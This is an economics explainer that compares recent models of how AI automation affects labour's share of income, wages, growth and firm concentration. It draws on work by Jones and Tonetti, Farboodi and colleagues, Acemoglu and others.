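Scale accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over workers. The rest comes from differences in how productive AI and workers are at each task once the firm has paid the fixed cost. In the example, an inspection by AI costs 2 cents if the firm does ten million a year, but $1.01 if it does 100,000. Doubling the running cost would add only a cent to either figure. Scale probably matters so much because the number of times firms do a task varies far more than the cost of running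 the AI.

In the projection, labour's share falls and then recovers because the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and later drops below it. Unlike σ, this elasticity includes the effect of newly automated tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, and a 10 per cent fall in AI's cost leads firms to automate one more task in every hundred. If AI was doing 5 per cent of tasks, the extra task adds a fifth to AI's work, and the overall elasticity is about 2.3. If AI was already doing half of all tasks, the overall elasticity is about 0.9. Cheaper computing then mainly lowers the cost of tasks that AI already does, which raises labour's share through the Baumol effect.

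This recovery applies to a single technology that can do only visual tasks. If language models and robots take over other tasks in the meantime, labour's share in the whole economy could keep falling.

Real wages rise throughout the projection. The abstracts don't give the size of the fall in labour's share, and it can't be inferred from the modest gain in output. In the earlier example of an economy of identical workshops, automation raised output by only 5 per cent while labour's share fell by ten percentage points.

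Some results differ between drafts. The abstract on OxTalks projects that output will be about 18 per cent higher by 2075, but in the March 2026 draft Lashkari and colleagues put the gain at about 7 per cent. The March draft attributes three-quarters of AI's varying advantage to scale, compared with 63 per cent in the May abstract. The adoption figures for 2035 are the same in both 2026 versions.

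### How shared AI services change the projection

A supplier that trains one model for many customers can spread the fixed cost over all of them. Suppose a hundred small firms each do 100,000 inspections a year. If each firm trained its own model, an inspection would cost $1.01, so they would all keep using workers, who cost 11 cents per inspection. If they share a model, an inspection costs 2 cents plus the supplier's profit, so they can all automate.

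Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm deploys its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the pay for work exposed to computer vision. The figure rises sharply when all firms doing the same task share a service, and firms that adopt the service typically automate most of the task. Sharing therefore makes labour's share fall sooner and further, but weakens the advantage of large firms.

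Scale would still matter for tasks that few people do anywhere, because a supplier would have few customers to share the cost. It would also matter if each customer needed its own version. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that spreading AI through the economy will take much costly customisation. So the 63 per cent figure is a better guide for AI that firms must train on their own images than for a language model that works from written instructions.

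### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

Machines have taken over many tasks in the past without greatly reducing labour's share. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the fraction of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 72 per cent in 2000. Over the same period, capital's share of income fell from 35 to 33 per cent. By 2023, machines did 81 per cent of tasks and capital's share was 42 per cent.

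Automation raised capital's share, but the Baumol effect largely offset this as machines improved at the tasks they already did. For example, computers' share of business income rose to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms now use vastly more computing power.

Jones and Tonetti then work out how much automation contributed to growth, using a σ of 0.3. They divide the growth of *total factor productivity*, the output that firms get from given amounts of capital and labour, into two parts:

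productivity growth = general progress + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

Productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and that gap multiplied by capital's average share of 0.35 accounts for all of the growth. General progress, which includes workers getting better at their tasks, contributed at most −0.1 points a year.

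A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch brings no gain until the machine improves. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, machines would have become so cheap at the tasks they already did that capital's share would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would then have made little difference to output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower.

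The 87 per cent estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was half as fast, their lower limit on the gap between machines and workers drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated loss also depends on σ, falling to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rising to 134 per cent, more than all the growth, if σ is 0.5.

### When AI makes half of all paid work free

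Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work at no cost. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With a σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, because the other tasks still limit it.

This calculation holds everything else fixed, so the people who did cognitive work do not move to other work. The table extends the calculation, first by letting them move to the remaining jobs, and then by also letting firms buy more capital. The table assumes that all workers earn the same and can do each other's jobs.

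| What happens after cognitive work becomes free | Output | Labour's share | Pay per person in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | 67% | |
| Displaced workers stay out of work, and capital is fixed | +19% | 50% | +78% |
| Displaced workers take other jobs, and capital is fixed | +48% | 17% | −63% |
| Displaced workers take other jobs, and firms can get more capital at the same price | +169% | 67% | +169% |

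If capital is fixed, twice as many people compete for the remaining jobs and capital becomes the scarce input, so capital receives most of the income. If firms can expand their capital, labour becomes scarce again and its share recovers completely. A projection for the next few years can therefore differ greatly from a long-run one, even if AI does the same tasks in both.

### Three possible long-run outcomes

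To project growth over a longer period, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. The long-run result depends on the last few tasks:

- If people must always do some tasks, such as 3 per cent of the total, capital's share eventually falls to zero and labour's rises to 100 per cent.
- If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 per cent.
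- If the tasks left to people keep shrinking but never quite disappear, capital's share stays near 36 per cent.

Labour's share can reach 100 per cent because machine work becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. Jones and Tonetti's figure for the fraction of tasks that people keep is illustrative. When machines improve at the historical rate for private business, economic growth is almost the same in all three versions for the next 75 years, so growth data can't show which outcome is coming. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its earlier trend, compared with 19 per cent in their January draft.

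The differences appear much sooner if machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

### Whether AI can learn every task

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how AI might come to do the last tasks. Each time anyone does a task, the economy gains data that can train AI to do it. AI's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η (eta), which is below one, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent.

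The result depends on whether σ is above or below 1/η, which is 5 in this example. If σ is below 5, firms still need tasks for which AI has little data, so people keep doing them, which produces more data. AI eventually learns these tasks too, and automation approaches 100 per cent. Wages rise at first and then level off, and capital's share approaches one.

If σ is above 5 and data helps AI much more at some tasks than at others, firms concentrate on the tasks that AI does best. People permanently keep a fraction of tasks, and their wages grow without limit, but output grows faster, so capital's share still approaches 1. Most evidence puts σ below 1, so full automation is the more relevant case.

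Capital's share would go to zero only if σ were below one and AI kept improving at its existing tasks without taking over new ones. Farboodi and colleagues show that this can't continue in their model, because as AI's work becomes almost free, AI also becomes cheaper than a worker at the next task. This holds only if AI improves without limit at every task. Jones and Tonetti get a labour share of 100 per cent by assuming instead that AI never becomes good enough at some tasks to take them over.

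Full automation could take a very long time. With a fixed amount of capital and an η of 0.2, halving the fraction of tasks left to people eventually takes 15 times as long as the whole process up to that point. Automation is much faster if firms can also accumulate capital.

### Wages when AI can do all essential work

Farboodi and colleagues cite a similar result from Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Wages also level off in his model, where capital accumulates but AI's productivity at each task stays the same.

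When AI can do all the work that output depends on, the cost of AI limits wages. If the computing needed to replace an hour of a worker's labour costs 30 dollars, no employer will pay the worker more than 30 dollars an hour. Suppose wages reach this limit when labour's share is 60 per cent, and output then doubles every ten years while employment and the cost of computing stay the same. Labour's share falls to 30 per cent after ten years and to less than 2 per cent after fifty. Labour's output elasticity falls with it, so by then one per cent more labour would add less than 0.02 per cent to output.

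People can still have jobs in such an economy, and the limit on their pay may be well above today's wages. Pay could exceed that limit where customers specifically want a person, as they might for nursing or live music.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. He took about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those, the figure from *Beyond AI Exposure*, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Multiplying this by an average saving of about 14 per cent gives the 0.66 per cent.

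That range of tasks now looks much too narrow. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40 per cent of their job tasks. If AI eventually saved the same 14 per cent on 40 per cent of tasks, productivity would rise by nearly 6 per cent.

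Workers who use AI for a task haven't necessarily handed it over. At least half of workers use AI on fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. Acemoglu underestimated what AI would be able to do, but the fraction of work that AI has taken over could still be small. If σ is one, a labour share of 60 per cent falls to 57 per cent when AI takes over 4.6 per cent of paid work, and to 36 per cent when it takes over 40 per cent.

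### What the projections imply for concentration

Most of these models can't project concentration, because they treat the economy as one representative firm or as many firms of the same size. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that all firms share their data for free, which rules out the advantage a firm like KPMG gets from its own archive.

In the model by Lashkari and colleagues, fixed costs give large firms an advantage. Larger firms adopt AI first, so concentration would probably rise and might then fall as smaller firms follow, as in earlier models of robots and AI with fixed costs. The abstract gives no figure for concentration.

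In the table, the entries on concentration for computer vision are inferences from who adopts.

| Projection | Main assumption | Labour's share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lashkari and colleagues | Each firm pays to train AI for its own visual tasks, and computing gets cheaper | Falls, then recovers | Probably rises at first, then may fall |
| Li and colleagues, with shared services | Suppliers spread training costs over many firms | No projection, but more automation would lower it | Rises less, or not at all |
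| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years | Falls from 60% to about 57% if σ is one | Silent on firms |
| Jones and Tonetti, permanent human tasks | People always do some essential tasks | Approaches 100% | Silent on firms |
| Jones and Tonetti, gradual automation | Human tasks shrink but never disappear | Stays near 64% | Silent on firms |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Machines eventually do every task | Falls to zero | Silent on firms |
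| Farboodi and colleagues, σ below 1/η | AI eventually learns every task | Approaches zero while wages level off | Silent on firms |
| Farboodi and colleagues, σ above 1/η | Firms concentrate on the tasks AI does best | Approaches zero while wages keep rising | Silent on firms |
| Restrepo | AI can do all essential work, and capital accumulates | Approaches zero while wages level off | Silent on firms |
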